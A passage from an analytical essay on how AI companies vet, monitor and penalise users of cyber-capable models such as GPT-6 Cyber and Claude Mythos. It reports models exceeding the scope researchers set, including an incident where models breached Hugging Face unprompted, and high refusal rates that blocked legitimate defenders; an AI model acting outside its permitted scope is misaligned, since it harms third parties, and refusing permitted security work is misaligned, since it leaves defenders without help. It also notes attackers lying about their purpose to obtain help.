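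The paid plan and the security key burden honest and malicious users equally, and the burden is far too small to deter someone who wants a working exploit. The key helps in a different way. Its sign-in credential can't be copied to another device, so a thief who steals a password can't use the account, and the owner can't easily sell access to several strangers. This reduces account hijacking, which also makes deposits less effective.

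Anthropic also considers factors that have little to do with an applicant's intent. These include the legal environment an organisation operates in and whether someone could compel it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These are sensible precautions against a government using an honest company's credential, but they make a refusal weak evidence about the applicant's own plans.

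OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that its identity and use-case checks will not prevent all misuse, and says they work alongside other safeguards. For an approved user, those safeguards are mainly monitoring and penalties.

### Monitoring and penalties

Anthropic requires approved users to let it retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse. Automated systems flag suspicious activity and people review the flags. Organisations that already have permission to use Fable or Mythos without data retention can also do so under the verification programme. Anthropic plans to replace this exception with a system that lets eligible companies keep the data on cloud systems they control. For now, the exception probably makes it harder for Anthropic to investigate some approved users after the fact.

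OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Cyber more closely than its other models. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, the company compares what the model does with what the user has permission to do, and by default it accepts API requests only from networks it has approved. These checks help limit the model's work to systems the user has permission to test.

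They also address a risk that vetting users can't remove, which is that a model may do harm nobody asked for. In July, for example, OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face without any user asking them to. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the newer model as trained to stay within the scope researchers set. In tests without safety instructions, it exceeded that scope in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. Even an honest, well-credentialed tester could have caused harm with the older model.

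The penalties are mostly contractual. Under OpenAI's published terms for organisations in its trusted-access programme, false information in an application is a material breach of contract. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund whenever it considers this necessary. If someone uses a customer's access in breach of the terms and a third party claims compensation, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply.

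This works like a deposit that nobody has to pay in advance, which makes it easier than an ordinary deposit for honest users with little money. A large security firm risks a great deal, and the terms also give it a reason to watch its own employees, whose plans it can judge better than OpenAI can. A front company with no assets risks almost nothing, so the threat is weakest against the applicants most likely to be planning harm.

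Both companies also try to stop approved users from passing on their access. OpenAI bans resale and use on behalf of outside customers. Anthropic lets an approved organisation do security work for its customers if the organisation gets separate approval, a company officer signs off, and the customers see only finished work, such as a report or patched code. Anthropic isn't yet accepting applications for products that customers operate themselves.

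Anthropic also offers some of Mythos's abilities to people who aren't approved to use it freely. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a scanning service in which business customers can use the model to find vulnerabilities in their code and suggest patches. Customers get results about particular code instead of a general tool. A malicious customer could presumably upload someone else's open-source code, so the service limits what customers can do but doesn't establish their intent.

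An individual who loses access to Daybreak returns to the standard version of OpenAI's models. That is a small loss for a malicious user who already has what she wanted. The more serious consequence is that OpenAI knows her name, if the ID was really hers.

### How many people get in

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published enough to judge how accurate its checks are. Glasswing started with about 50 members and grew to about 200 in June (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). OpenAI says "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak (The Vanguard USA, *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*). Neither company appears to have said how many applicants it refused, how long applicants waited or how many members it removed for misuse.

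Suppose Daybreak has 5,000 members and the payoffs in the running example apply, so each honest member gains 3 from the full answer and each malicious one adds 1,950 of harm. The scheme is then better than giving everyone the bounded answer only if it admits at most seven malicious members. The real stakes in computer security are surely different, but the calculation shows that even a small screening error could matter. No published figure shows whether OpenAI has made one.

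There is better evidence that approved users do useful work. Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. Developers or researchers have so far rated more than 33,000 of the combined total critical or high in severity. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because the partners' figures come from a survey of only some partners.

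These numbers suggest that the full answer is worth a lot to honest users, and perhaps much more compared with the bounded answer than the running example assumes. They don't show how many of the flaws the partners could have found with a public model, and they don't rule out misuse, since an organisation that reports a thousand flaws may also employ someone who sells a flaw instead of reporting it.

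There is less public information about access schemes for biology. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 describes a special access programme that lets vetted customers in fields such as biodefence use a less restricted model. As in the cyber programmes, a credential unlocks fuller answers. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published numbers of applicants, refusals or removals here either.

### Honest users who can't get access

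The clearest evidence of mistakes comes from people who lost access to Daybreak. In August 2026, a technical fault in OpenAI's verification process removed some approved individuals' access. OpenAI apologised and asked them to apply again, but did not guarantee that they would regain it. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a person who had been a member for more than a month says they reapplied and were told they were ineligible. Unless the rules had changed in the meantime, either the original approval or the later refusal was a mistake.

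In another thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a user reports losing access after one day, with no explanation. A third thread, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, is about someone OpenAI turned down even though they had passed the ID check run by Persona, an outside company. A reply on the forum said the programme allowed no retries or appeals. OpenAI's later guidance says that some people may get another attempt, but its support staff still can't override a decision or explain the checks behind it.

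People who get access without trouble seldom start threads about it, so these complaints can't show how common the problem is. Some of the refusals may also have been correct. OpenAI has a reason to keep its checks secret, because a malicious applicant who learned which one she had failed could fix that part of her story. But the secrecy also makes it hard for an honest consultant to correct a mistake, because she doesn't know whether OpenAI objected to her passport, her country or her work.

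Independent researchers face a firmer limit. When OpenAI announced its two tiers in August, it said both were available to approved individuals. By late November, it was taking applications for Red only from organisations, though some individuals had access as an exception. Anthropic likewise limits individuals to Defense Access. A professional tester who works alone therefore can't apply for the help that a tester at a large firm gets, even with a client's written permission. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions.

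This rule has some justification, because an organisation is easier to hold responsible than a person and can supervise its staff, but it still treats affiliation as a substitute for intent. It excludes honest freelancers and could admit a malicious employee of an approved firm. Both companies subsidise defenders with limited resources. Anthropic has promised $35 million in credits for open-source security, and OpenAI has a $1 billion programme for government agencies and essential services. These subsidies make access cheaper for those who qualify, but don't help someone without the right kind of employer.

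### Access in an emergency

Even a quick review may take too long for an organisation under attack. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates across leading models. Hugging Face's responders had the same problem in July. Alex Goller of Illumio says in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* that Daybreak Blue fixes this problem. However, it does so only for organisations that applied before the attack, because one that applies during an attack may still be waiting for a decision a week later.

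Many hospitals restrict each patient's record to the staff treating that patient, but a doctor who urgently needs another record can override the restriction by stating a reason. The hospital grants access immediately and can audit it later. An AI company could similarly give a full answer to anyone who declares an emergency and investigate afterwards.

The record of these overrides is discouraging. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the logs of a hospital's electronic record system. Staff used the override far too often for it to count as an exception. Most of their reasons were uninformative or missing, and there were too many entries to check for misuse. The study covers one system from twenty years ago, but the difficulty would be worse for a company with many more users.

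If each of 5,000 approved users declared one emergency a week, and a reviewer needed 20 minutes to check each one, the company would need about 42 full-time reviewers. About four reviewers could check a random tenth of the cases, but a malicious user would then have a 90% chance of escaping review each time.

Unlike an AI company, a hospital also employs the people it is checking, so it can dismiss them, and it can look up whether the patient was on their ward that day. An AI company would have to ask an outside organisation whether an attack had taken place. It might do best to offer emergency access only to organisations it had verified beforehand. This would have helped Hugging Face if it had registered, but it would not help a small company that had never heard of the scheme.

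Anthropic does something similar for red teams, giving qualifying organisations Defense Access while they wait for a decision on the higher tier. The delay then disrupts honest applicants less, and the tests described above suggest that a malicious applicant who got in this way would still be blocked in most attempts at a full operation.

### False purposes in reported misuse

Companies' reports on misuse confirm that malicious users lie about why they want help, as the theory of cheap talk predicts. The main example is Anthropic's November 2025 account of a cyber-espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, whose operators claimed a legitimate purpose for their requests.

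It is harder to say how common such lies are. Threat reports include only the misuse that a company found, and a group with a better cover story is less likely to appear in one. They also omit how often honest users make the same claims, so nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio from them.

The GTG-1002 campaign also took place before either company's cyber access programme began, so it doesn't show whether those programmes would have stopped it. An identity check might have deterred the operators or given investigators a name. But a well-funded group could set up a real company, hire people with clean records and wait. Anthropic's review of an organisation's main business, its customers and its legal environment seems better suited to this kind of applicant than a passport check.

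### Openly released models

Every scheme described here restricts only the models a company runs itself. Anyone with suitable hardware can download an openly released model and remove its safeguards, and no one can then ask for an ID or withdraw access. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed.

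The complaint is strongest for tasks that open models already do well. Restricting those tasks on a closed model prevents little harm because attackers can switch to an open model, while honest users without approval lose time or have to switch too. The complaint is weaker for tasks that only the best closed models can do, because attackers have no alternative and approved defenders get the kind of head start that Gans analysed.

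How long the head start lasts depends on how far open models lag behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the gap averaged about three months. That estimate is more than a year old and concerns general ability, so the gap for hacking may be shorter or longer. If the gap for hacking were three months, an organisation that waited three weeks for approval would lose nearly a quarter of its head start.

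A short lag also means the tiers need frequent revision, because a restriction that prevents harm in September may only inconvenience defenders by the following spring. OpenAI still requires approval for Red with its newer GPT-6.2 Astra, but it says it is working to extend reduced refusals on that model to Daybreak Blue.
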